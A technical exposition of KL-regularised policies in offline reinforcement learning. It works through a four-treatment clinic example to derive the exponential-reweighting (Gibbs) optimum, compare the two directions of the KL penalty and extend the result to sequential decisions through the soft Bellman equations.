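# KL-regularised policies as exponential reweightings of a reference policy, and their use in learning cautiously from logged data

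## Learning a new policy from logged decisions

Offline learning, which many authors call offline or batch reinforcement learning, means learning a policy (a rule for making decisions) from a fixed record of earlier decisions and their outcomes, without trying out new decisions during learning. A common cautious method is to score each candidate policy by its value, as estimated from the record, minus a penalty for how far it departs from a reference policy, often the one that produced the record. The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

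Medicine is a standard example of a field where policies are learned from logged decisions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that clinicians would find it hard to treat a patient with even a fully trained policy and could not consider using a partly trained one, so the policy has to be learned from past patients' treatment histories. Their other examples are recorded conversations between customers and human operators, and the data a robot collected while learning earlier skills. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) treats learning from recommendation logs as the same kind of problem. Training language models on stored, scored responses is another example. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe a KL penalty towards a purely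 predictive "base policy" as universal among the leading language models of the time.

### One clinic's records

Suppose a clinic has treated 1,000 patients who all presented in the same way. The *state*, s, is what the clinic knew about a patient when it chose a treatment. The *action*, a, is the treatment chosen, which is A, B, C or D. The *reward* is the score the clinic later gave to how the patient fared. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The doctors followed a policy, even if they could not have written it down, and it is called the *behaviour policy* because it produced the data. A learner often has to estimate it from how frequently each action appears in the log. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) allows for logs from several, possibly unknown, behaviour policies.

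The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected total future reward after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. At this clinic no further decisions follow the treatment, so Q(s,a) is the average reward for treatment a over a great many patients in state s.

| Treatment | Times logged | Logged probability | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
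| B | 300 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 90 | 0.09 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D | 10 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Someone who has only the log never sees the true values in the last column. The true value of the doctors' policy is the average of those values, weighted by how often the doctors choose each treatment: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.09 × 2.0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.235. The same average over the estimates is 1.27. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus this average for the state, so D has an estimated advantage of +2.73 and a true one of −0.735. Subtracting the average shifts all four treatments equally, so their ranking does not change.

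The obvious way to use the log is to adopt the *greedy* policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate. Here it gives every patient D. Its estimated value is 4.0, more than three times that of the doctors' policy, but its true value is 0.5, well under half that of the doctors' policy.

### Why the highest estimate misleads

If individual rewards have standard deviation σ, the average of n of them has a standard error of σ/√n. With equal σ, the estimate for D, which averages only 10 patients, is therefore almost eight times as noisy as the estimate for A, which averages 600. A single outcome 35 points above the rest would raise an average of 10 by 3.5, which is the entire error in D's estimate, but would raise an average of 600 by less than 0.06.

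Noise alone would be harmless if it cancelled out. With symmetric errors D could as easily have come out at −3.0, and the greedy policy would then have ignored it. The trouble is that taking a maximum keeps the errors in one direction and discards the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, states the underlying inequality for any random scores X_a:

E[max_a X_a] ≥ max_a E[X_a]

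The largest score is at least as large as any given action's score, including the best action's, so the same is true of their expectations. For four actions of equal true value, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 1.03σ on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point about learned action values and adds that the overestimate is worse for actions outside the data, where the errors vary more. A greedy rule is therefore biased towards the actions that the log covers worst.

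*Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing among treatments in randomised experiments, separates the gap between the winner's estimate and the winner's own true mean from the gap between that estimate and the truly best mean. For the clinic these are 3.5 and 2.0. The patients' loss is different from both gaps. It is the difference between C's true value and D's, which is 1.5. A person who cares only about outcomes would accept a badly inflated estimate for a treatment that really was the best one.

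The greedy rule can fail even on expert data, where good decisions dominate the log. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a case where the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the others appears in the log only once and happens to give 1, its estimated reward is 1, and the greedy rule picks it over an action with hundreds of consistent records. The paper proves that for any log of 500 or more decisions, and any chosen loss below 0.3 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, there is a problem in which the best action has over 90 per cent of the logging probability and the greedy choice still loses that amount in expectation. This is a worst-case result, since the problem may change with the size of the log.

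So far each estimate has been an average over at least a few real outcomes. Where states are many, the learner fits a function to the log and reads off values for actions that the log may not contain at all. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave the resulting mistakes the name *extrapolation error*. They traced it to missing data, to finite samples that misrepresent what follows an action, and to a fitting procedure that weights accuracy by how often the log contains an action instead of by how often the new policy would take it. The error can go either way. Maximisation again turns it into overestimation, and in problems with several steps the overestimate spreads. A common training target for Q(s,a) is

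r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, a′ an action available there, and γ a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. If the maximum lands on an unlogged action with an inflated value, the inflation passes into the estimate for the earlier state, and from there further back. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as contamination of the other estimates.

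Fujimoto and colleagues' clearest experiment used a simulated robot called Hopper and DDPG, a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions. Two copies of the algorithm trained side by side on identical data, but only one chose the actions that generated it. The copy that learned only from the stored results did worse in every trial. In another run, the learner had a million steps from a trained expert, but it soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken, and it failed to learn while its value estimates diverged. The first comparison holds both data and algorithm fixed, so it is good evidence that acting matters, though it doesn't show how much each of the three causes contributed. Fujimoto and colleagues plausibly explain the difference by noting that an agent that overrates an action while it can still act will try the action, see the poor result and revise the estimate, whereas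 an agent learning from a fixed log never gets that correction.

Better models do not necessarily remove the problem. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities so that no assignment rule could produce higher employment than random placement. They then learned a rule from the simulated records and scored it with a predictive model, as published work on refugee matching had done. The model predicted gains of around 60 per cent. Their theoretical examples show that false gains can persist even when the model is accurate on held-out data and a separate sample is used for evaluation. The bias arises because models shrink their predictions towards zero where data are sparse, and a new policy can concentrate on the cases where this makes it look better than it is.

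### Three things "safe" can mean

Papers on offline learning often promise a "safe" policy, and the word covers at least three different aims.

Caution sometimes means avoiding actions whose value the data cannot support. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) observe that a policy trained to maximise estimated values drifts towards unlogged actions whose values are overestimated, so they learn values that err on the low side. In their analysis, the sampling error for an action shrinks with the square root of the number of times it appears in the log. The clinic's log has too few records of D to support an estimate of its value, but its 600 records of A are more than enough to evaluate a policy of always giving A.

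Yet always giving A is worth 1.0, while the doctors' existing policy is worth 1.235. A hospital manager who asks whether a new policy is safe may well mean that patients should do no worse than they do now, and always giving A fails that standard. Bastani and colleagues call the gain over the existing policy *policy improvement*. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a form of Q-learning confined to logged actions will match or outperform the behaviour policy from any logged state, but the proof assumes that each action has a single fixed consequence. The same treatment can have different outcomes, and guarantees that allow for this need additional techniques.

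The remaining sense concerns conduct, which Cohen and colleagues put as a maxim for the learner from someone it should resemble: "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". They assume only that this person avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that the person is right about everything. Suppose a trusted senior doctor at the clinic would never prescribe C, because of a rare side effect that the reward does not include. Always giving C has 90 records in its support and the highest available true value, 2.0, so it is safe in both of the earlier senses, but not in this one.

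### Paying to depart from a reference

Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count constraining the new policy to the behaviour policy among the simplest remedies for the mismatch between log and learner. The KL penalty is a soft version of such a constraint. It needs a *reference policy*, π_ref, from which to measure departures, and for a single state the divergence is

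KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_a π(a|s) · log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]

The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio over actions drawn from the new policy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if the new policy gives any probability to an action the reference never takes. With the doctors' policy as the reference, always giving A has a divergence of log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, and always giving D has a divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats.

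The penalised objective asks for the policy with the highest expected action value after a deduction of β for every nat of divergence:

maximise over π: Σ_a π(a|s) · Q(s,a) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The *temperature* β sets how heavily divergence from the reference is penalised relative to value. A large β keeps the policy near the reference, while a small β lets it favour actions with high estimated values. Many papers, including *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026), write this weight as 1/η. In practice Q is an estimate, so the penalised policy relies on the same flawed values as the greedy rule. The four policies below show what the penalty can and cannot do about these errors.

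| Policy | KL from the doctors' policy | Estimated value | Penalised score, β = 1 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors' own | 0 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.235 |
| 0.10 of probability moved from A to C | 0.05 | 1.37 | 1.32 | 1.335 |
| 0.10 of probability moved from A to D | 0.17 | 1.57 | 1.40 | 1.185 |
| Always D | 4.61 | 4.00 | −0.61 | 0.50 |

At β = 1 the penalty rules out the greedy policy. The penalty for moving patients to D is also more than three times the penalty for moving the same number to C, because D starts out rarer. But it is too small to offset an error of 3.5, so the move to D still scores highest, although it leaves patients slightly worse off than before. Doubling β lowers the score of that move to 1.22, below that of the doctors' own policy. It also lowers the score of the beneficial move to C to 1.27, level with making no change.

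The penalty addresses the first sense of "safe" only by proxy. It depends on how rare an action is under the reference, whereas the reliability of an estimate depends on how many times the action appears in the log. If the clinic had a million records in the same proportions, D would have data from 10,000 patients and a fairly reliable estimate, but the penalty at a given β would be the same. The proxy is weaker still when the reference is not the policy that produced the data. In that case, as Hao and colleagues note, the penalty no longer ties the learner directly to the behaviour policy.

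*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) maximises return within a fixed distance of an expert's policy, and claims that the result nearly complies with the expert's constraints and achieves a return at least as good as the expert's. The second claim is partly justified, because the expert's own policy lies within the permitted distance, so an exact maximiser of true return would do at least as well. However, the paper's objective adds a bonus for randomness, so maximising it can reduce the return below the expert's. Anyone who has only a log is also maximising an estimate of the return, not the true return. The small move from A to D gives a policy that is close to the doctors' policy, at 0.17 nats, but worse than it.

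Staying close to the reference helps most with the third sense, provided that the reference is the trusted person's policy. Cohen and colleagues argue that outcomes that are very unlikely under the reference stay very unlikely under a policy with a small divergence from it. They also show how easily the reference can fail to match the trusted person's policy. Suppose the senior doctor never gives a certain drug, but a model trained to imitate her gives it one time in a thousand because her records don't quite rule it out. A policy that copies the model has infinite divergence from the doctor's policy, even though its divergence from the model is zero.

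## Why the best penalised policy is the reference times an exponential

Of the four policies scored for the clinic at β = 1, the best moved a tenth of the probability from A to D and reached 1.40. The highest score that any policy can reach is 1.43, and the policy that reaches it has a formula:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β)

The *Gibbs policy* multiplies each action's reference probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the action's value, then divides by the *normaliser* Z(s) so that the probabilities sum to one. It is quick to compute for the clinic, with the doctors' policy as the reference and β = 1.

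| Treatment | Reference probability | exp(estimated value) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 2.718 | 1.631 | 0.390 |
| B | 0.30 | 4.482 | 1.345 | 0.321 |
| C | 0.09 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.159 |
| D | 0.01 | 54.598 | 0.546 | 0.130 |

The products sum to a Z of about 4.186. The new policy has an estimated value of 1.711 and a KL divergence of 0.279 nats from the doctors' policy, which gives the score of 1.43. It also raises D from 1 patient in 100 to 13 in 100, entirely because of a wrong estimate. The derivation takes Q as given, so it holds even when Q's values are wrong.

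### Derivation with a Lagrange multiplier

Only one state is involved, so s can stay out of the notation. The task is to choose the probabilities π(a) that maximise the penalised score, subject to their summing to one. A Lagrange multiplier λ brings that constraint into the objective:

L = Σ_a π(a)Q(a) − β Σ_a π(a) log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − λ(Σ_a π(a) − 1)

At a maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero:

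Q(a) − β log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(Q(a)/β) · exp(−1 − λ/β)

The last factor is the same for every action, so it must equal 1/Z for the probabilities to sum to one. This gives the formula above.

The Lagrangian left out the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative. Belousov and Peters (2018), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, explain why this is harmless for the KL divergence. As π(a) approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the gain in the objective per unit of probability added to the action grows without limit, however low the action's value. The objective is also strictly concave, because its second derivative with respect to π(a) is −β/π(a), which is always negative. The point where the derivative of the Lagrangian is zero is therefore the only maximum.

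The zero-derivative condition makes Q(a) − β log[π*(a)/π_ref(a)], an action's value net of its marginal penalty, equal across all actions. For A this is 1.0 + 0.432 and for D it is 4.0 − 2.568, so both equal 1.432. If one treatment had a higher net value than another, shifting a little probability to it from the other would raise the score. The common value is β·log Z, the *soft value* of the state, which is the highest penalised score any policy can attain there.

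### What every other policy loses

A second proof needs no calculus and yields more. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives, for every action the reference allows,

Q(a) = β·log Z + β·log[π*(a)/π_ref(a)]

Now average both sides over the actions of any policy π, and subtract β·KL(π‖π_ref). The terms in log π_ref cancel, which leaves

E_π[Q] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

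where E_π[Q] is the average value over actions drawn from π. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, state this identity for any policy that the reference supports.

On the right-hand side, β·log Z does not depend on π. The other term contains a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals the Gibbs policy π*. This is Gibbs' inequality, which follows from averaging log x ≤ x − 1 over π, with x = π*(a)/π(a). The Gibbs policy is therefore the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves uniqueness in this way.

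The identity also implies that a policy π scores exactly β·KL(π‖π*) below the soft value. The doctors' own policy scores 1.27, which is 0.162 below the soft value. Always giving D scores 2.04 below it, which is log(1/0.130). *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses the equivalent result for sequences of decisions.

The same calculation gives the loss from a mistaken estimate. If the clinic knew that D was worth 0.5, its best policy at β = 1 would give D to about 1 patient in 220 and have a penalised score of 1.297. The policy in the table has a true value of 1.254, and after the penalty of 0.279 it scores 0.975. Its shortfall from the best score is 0.321, which equals the KL divergence from the mistaken Gibbs policy to the correct one. The doctors' unchanged policy scores 1.235, which is also higher than the mistaken policy's score.

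Both proofs require π_ref to be positive wherever π is, since otherwise the penalty is infinite. They also require Z to be finite. It always is with four treatments and finite values, but for a continuous action such as a dose, Z is an integral that can diverge. Suppose logged doses x follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the estimated value rises linearly with slope c, Z is finite and the Gibbs policy is the same normal distribution with its mean raised by cσ²/β. If the estimate instead contains a term kx², Z is infinite once k/β reaches 1/(2σ²). The penalty is then too weak to offset the estimated value of extreme doses, and no best policy exists. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) adds the technical condition that Q must have a finite average magnitude under the reweighted distribution. Without it, the value and the penalty at the supposed optimum can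 both be infinite, which leaves their difference undefined.

This mathematics originated outside reinforcement learning. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) attributes the underlying principle essentially to Josiah Willard Gibbs's work on statistical physics, where energy corresponds to −Q and temperature to β. In *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025) trace the finite case to an exercise in a 1959 book by Solomon Kullback. They note that the general result is usually named after Donsker and Varadhan, for their work in the 1970s, and that Arnold Zellner rediscovered it in statistics in 1988. Statisticians call the reweighting *exponential tilting*.

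### What happens to each action's probability

Adding the same constant c to every value in a state leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies both Z and every product in the table by exp(c/β), and the factor cancels. Advantages therefore give the same policy as action values. If the clinic subtracts the doctors' average of 1.27 from each estimate, the probabilities stay the same and the soft value becomes 0.162, the most that any policy can gain over the doctors' in penalised score. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) finds the same invariance for a broader family of penalties. Doubling every reward, however, has the same effect on the policy as halving β, so β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards.

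For any two actions a and b, Z drops out of the comparison:

log[π*(a)/π*(b)] = log[π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + [Q(a) − Q(b)]/β

The doctors chose A sixty times as often as D. D's estimate is 3 points higher than A's, which multiplies D's odds against A by e³, or about 20, so A is only three times as likely as D. With D's true value, A would have been 99 times as likely. In general, an error of δ in one action's value multiplies that action's odds against every other action by exp(δ/β). D's error is 3.5, so the factor is 33. A, B and C keep the same proportions to one another whatever D's estimate is, so each loses the same fraction of its probability because of D's error.

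A ceiling on these changes follows from the range of the values. Z is an average of exp(Q/β) over the reference policy, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of those weights. If the values in a state span a range R, then for every action the reference allows

exp(−R/β) ≤ π*(a)/π_ref(a) ≤ exp(R/β)

At the clinic R is 3, so the bound at β = 1 is a factor of 20, while D's probability rises by a factor of 13. The bound also applies to any set of actions. If the doctors choose one of a group of dangerous treatments one time in a million, the Gibbs policy chooses from that group at most 20 times in a million. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) uses a version for two Gibbs policies that share a reference. With rewards between 0 and 1, each policy is within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference, so their probabilities differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β). The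 paper uses this to extend a bound on prediction error from the policies that gathered the data to a new policy.

The ceiling depends on the range of the estimated rewards, errors included, so how much it protects against error depends on where R comes from. If D's estimate had been 10 instead of 4, the ceiling would have been a factor of about 8,100, and D would have received 98 per cent of patients. A learner who knows that rewards lie within fixed limits can keep the estimates inside them, and the ceiling set by those limits then holds however bad the estimates are.

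The exponential multiplies the reference probability, so an action with zero reference probability keeps zero probability, however high its estimate. This is the firmest protection the penalty gives, but it applies only to actions that the reference rules out completely, and a single record of a treatment gives it a positive frequency in the log. The Gibbs policy also never removes an action that the reference allows, however harmful the action looks. This depends on the divergence. Belousov and Peters show that with a chi-squared penalty the new probabilities are linear in the advantage, and sufficiently poor actions can drop to zero. Forbidding C under a KL penalty requires taking it out of the reference or giving it a value of minus infinity.

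Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, pair this support property with a guarantee that the new policy is at least as good as the reference. For one decision, the guarantee follows because the reference has zero penalty, so a policy with a higher penalised score must beat it on value by at least the penalty. But the guarantee holds only for the values used in the formula, which in the clinic example are estimates. The clinic's new policy beats the doctors' by 0.44 on estimated value but by only 0.02 on true value. If D's true value had been 0.3 instead of 0.5, the new policy's true value would have been 1.228, slightly below the doctors' 1.233.

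As the temperature β grows without limit, every weight approaches one and the policy approaches the reference. As β falls to zero, the policy approaches the greedy choice among the actions with positive probability under the reference. If several of these actions tie for the highest value, they share the probability in their reference proportions.

| β | A | B | C | D | KL from the doctors' policy | Estimated value | True value |
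|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards infinity | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 1.270 | 1.235 |
| 5 | 0.566 | 0.313 | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 1.312 | 1.252 |
| 2 | 0.509 | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 1.403 | 1.270 |
| 1 | 0.390 | 0.321 | 0.159 | 0.130 | 0.279 | 1.711 | 1.254 |
| 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.660 | 2.499 | 3.155 | 0.846 |
| Towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.605 | 4.000 | 0.500 |

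Estimated value rises all the way down the table. True value rises at first, because the early shifts mostly favour B and C, whose estimates are sound, and then falls as D takes over. Someone who has only the log can see the estimated values but not the true ones, which makes it hard to choose β, or a KL limit that implies one.

### The reference as a prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(Q/β) as the likelihood and the Gibbs policy as the posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that this is the right way to understand the KL penalty in language-model training.

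The likelihood can be read as the probability of accepting a proposed treatment. Suppose the doctors propose treatments at their usual rates, and we accept each proposal with probability exp((Q(a) − 4)/β), where 4 is the highest estimate. At β = 1 we accept every proposal of D, 13.5 per cent of those of C, 8.2 per cent of B and 5.0 per cent of A. We accept only about 7.7 per cent of all proposals, and the distribution of treatments among them is exactly the Gibbs policy. In the Bayesian reading, acceptance is the "evidence" and this distribution is the posterior.

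The identity from the second proof then becomes a familiar result in statistics. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) calls the argument mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference, a method that approximates a posterior by maximising a score over simpler distributions. The score is a lower bound on log Z, and Singh and colleagues explain that the gap between them is the KL divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior.

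Korbak and colleagues draw two benefits from this. The first is that it explains why a penalty is useful even when the reward is perfect. Without one, the best language model would produce only the highest-scoring text, which they call *distribution collapse*. With the penalty, the target is a distribution that keeps much of the original model's variety. This argument is persuasive for text, where variety is useful in itself, but less so at the clinic, where a doctor who knew that C was best for these patients would have little reason to keep prescribing A.

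Their second benefit is that they separate choosing the target distribution from approximating it, two steps that can fail independently. The clinic's trouble with D is a fault in the target, because even exact sampling from the Gibbs policy would give D to 13 per cent of patients.

The likelihood is the weak part of the analogy. In ordinary Bayesian inference it comes from a model of how the data arose, and it becomes sharper as data accumulate. Here exp(Q/β) is simply stipulated, and it does not depend on the number of records behind Q. A statistician who was unsure about D would first pull its estimate towards a more plausible figure, but the Gibbs policy uses the estimate unadjusted. So the 13 per cent probability it gives D is not a degree of belief that D is the best treatment. Sequential decisions with random outcomes complicate the analogy further because, as Liu notes, exact conditioning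 also changes the assumed odds of good luck.

Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing training settings, which include β, and doesn't explain why average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training in earlier experiments by Bai and colleagues. The formula partly explains this pattern. If values under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average value by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ·√(2·KL). However, this relation connects the exact optima for different values of β, whereas the experiments tracked policies still in training.

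### Penalising in the other direction

KL divergence is not symmetric, and reversing its arguments gives a different best policy. Writing out the arguments avoids confusion, because papers name the two directions differently. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) calls KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse KL and KL(π_ref‖π) the forward KL, which is the usual convention in work on language models. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) swaps the two names.

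With the penalty β·KL(π_ref‖π), or β Σ_a π_ref(a) log[π_ref(a)/π(a)], setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

Q(a) + β·π_ref(a)/π(a) − λ = 0

and therefore

π(a) = β·π_ref(a)/(λ − Q(a))

This form has no exponential. The multiplier λ must exceed the highest value among the actions the reference allows, and it takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) derives this form and presents it alongside the exponential one. In general, λ has no simple expression, so *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) computes it numerically with Newton's method.

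For the clinic at β = 1, λ is about 4.016, and the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.199, 0.119, 0.045 and 0.637. D therefore receives 64 per cent of patients, compared with 13 per cent under the original penalty. The two directions give similar policies when β is large, since both policies then stay close to the reference. At β = 5, D receives 2.2 per cent under the reversed penalty and 1.7 per cent under the original, but at β = 2 it receives 29 and 4 per cent.

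This happens because KL(π_ref‖π) averages the log-ratio over the reference's actions, so D's term has a weight of only 0.01. Raising D's probability lowers that term, and the penalty increases only because patients are taken away from A, B and C. In effect, this penalty discourages abandoning what the doctors did, while KL(π‖π_ref) discourages doing what they rarely did.

The difference between the two penalties grows as D becomes rarer. Suppose the doctors had used D once in a million cases and the estimate were still 4.0. At β = 1, the best policy under KL(π‖π_ref) would give D to about 15 patients in a million, while the best policy under the reversed penalty would still give it to 63 per cent. Even if the doctors had never used D and the 4.0 were purely a model's extrapolation, the reversed penalty would stay finite and its best policy would still give D to 63 per cent of patients, so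 the support property would no longer hold. The reversed penalty does guarantee that no treatment the doctors used falls to zero, but this doesn't protect against extrapolation error.

It still has a practical attraction for someone with a fixed log. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) penalises KL(π_ref‖π) because stored samples from the reference are enough to estimate its gradient, whereas KL(π‖π_ref) is an average over actions drawn from the new policy. That is a sound reason on computational grounds, but it means accepting weaker protection against inflated values. (The direction of the KL also matters when a learner fits a restricted policy to a Gibbs target, which Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, investigate, but that is a separate choice from the direction of the penalty.)

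The reversed form suits a learner that can test its estimates. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* shows that the search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, approximately follows this form. AlphaZero simulates lines of play before it moves, and a neural network supplies the reference policy. If the search overrates a rare move, it then examines that move and can correct the value. The weight on the penalty also shrinks, roughly with the square root of the number of simulations, so the reference matters less as evidence accumulates. A clinic with a fixed log can't test its estimates this way, and it gains no new evidence to justify reducing the penalty.

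## Extending the result to sequences of decisions

A clinic usually sees a patient more than once, and the first treatment affects which decisions come later. For a sequence of decisions, the penalised objective adds up the rewards and deducts β for every nat of divergence in each state the policy visits:

maximise over π: E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · ( r(s_t,a_t) − β · KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_ref(·|s_t)) ) ]

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. The best policy is again a Gibbs policy in every state, provided that Q(s,a) includes the best penalised score available after the action.

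### Working backwards from the last decision

Nothing follows the last decision, so Q is simply the reward and the single-decision result applies. The best policy there is the Gibbs policy, and it attains the soft value V(s). One decision earlier, an action brings its immediate reward and leads to some next state s′, from which the best attainable score is V(s′). That score is the same however the patient reached s′, so the learner can treat it as a fixed payoff. The earlier decision is then a single decision too, and the argument repeats back to the start:

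Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = β · log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

These are the *soft Bellman equations*, which *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits to Ziebart and others (2008). Here Q includes the penalties for all later decisions but not for the current one. Hao and colleagues note that in every state the optimal policy gives nonzero probability to exactly the same actions as the reference policy, so the support property carries over.

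If the sequence has no last decision, the learner can start from any guess for Q and apply the first two equations repeatedly. Changing each value of Q by at most x changes V by at most x, so each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The guesses therefore converge to a single solution when γ is below one.

We can solve a two-step version of the clinic example by hand. To leave estimation errors aside, suppose the clinic knows the true values, so D is worth 0.5. Suppose also that B itself earns nothing and that its value of 1.5 comes from a follow-up visit. At that visit, the doctors stop treatment half the time, which earns 0, and give a second course the other half, which earns 3. Let β = 1, with no discounting.

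The calculation starts with the follow-up, whose soft value is log(0.5 × e⁰ + 0.5 × e³) = 2.355. The Gibbs policy gives the second course to 95 per cent of patients. At the first visit, B's Q is therefore 2.355 instead of 1.5, while A, C and D keep their values of 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5. Multiplying each option's reference probability by the exponential of its Q gives 1.631, 3.163, 0.665 and 0.016 for A, B, C and D, which sum to 5.475. The best policy gives them to 29.8, 57.8, 12.1 and 0.3 per cent of patients respectively, and its penalised score is log 5.475, or 1.700. A clinic that used the doctors' average of 1.5 for B would have underestimated the best attainable score as 1.297.

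### Which action values go in the exponent

Papers that write the policy as π_ref · exp(Q/β) use different Qs. Some use the reference policy's Q, which assumes that the reference makes every later decision. At the clinic, this Q is 1.5 for B. The resulting policy improves on the doctors', but 1.5 undervalues B because it leaves out the better decisions that the new policy will make at the follow-up. Other papers use the current policy's Q and repeat the calculation with each new policy. The soft-optimal Q from the equations above solves the whole penalised problem at once.

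The reference determines what the repeated version converges to. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a Q for any policy that subtracts the policy's later penalties for diverging from a fixed reference. With this Q, each pass chooses the action probabilities that maximise the penalised value, assuming the current policy is followed afterwards, so the penalised value cannot fall in any state. In a problem with a fixed number of decisions, the last decision is correct after one pass, the last two after two, and so on. The clinic therefore reaches the optimum in two passes.

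Many iterative methods instead penalise each new policy for departing from the previous one, so the reference policy changes with each update. Van Hoof, Neumann and Peters observe in *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss* that such a policy typically converges slowly to a deterministic one that maximises reward. The last two rows below show the same drift at the clinic.

| Policy | Patients given B | Second course after B | Expected reward | Penalised score against the doctors' policy |
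|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors' own | 30% | 50% | 1.235 | 1.235 |
| Gibbs policy from the doctors' Q | 37% | 95% | 1.863 | 1.611 |
| Gibbs policy from the soft-optimal Q | 58% | 95% | 2.193 | 1.700 |
| Two passes with a moving reference | 71% | 99.8% | 2.572 | 1.598 |
| Many passes with a moving reference | 100% | 100% | 3.000 | 1.103 |

The last policy is the best one for patients when the values are exact. When they are estimated, it would be the greedy policy from the beginning of the report, because nothing limits the sum of the small steps. To stay near the logged behaviour, a learner has to measure divergence from a fixed reference policy.

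The reference's own Q has an attraction for someone with a fixed log. If the doctors are the reference, it is the average of what actually happened to their patients, so no one has to estimate how an untried policy would continue. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, shows when this simpler Q is good enough. As β grows, a Gibbs policy built from any function Q̂ has a penalised return of

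return of π_ref + [‖Q‖² − ‖Q̂ − Q‖²] / (2β(1−γ)) + an error of order 1/β²

where Q is the reference's own action value. The squared norm is the average, over the reference's long-run states and actions, of the squared difference between a function and its mean in that state. So ‖Q‖² is the mean squared advantage. The middle term is largest when Q̂ equals Q, and the reference's own Q is therefore optimal up to an error of order 1/β².

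The clinic is a much smaller problem than the ones this theorem covers, but it behaves the same way. At β = 1, using the doctors' Q loses 0.089 of the 0.465 that the best policy gains over the doctors, or 19 per cent. At β = 5, it loses 0.001 of 0.082, or 1.3 per cent. The approximation is therefore best where the policy has little room to improve. Ollivier says it is unclear how far it extends in practice. When β is large, maximising the penalised return also amounts to one step of natural gradient, which measures step size by how much the action probabilities change.

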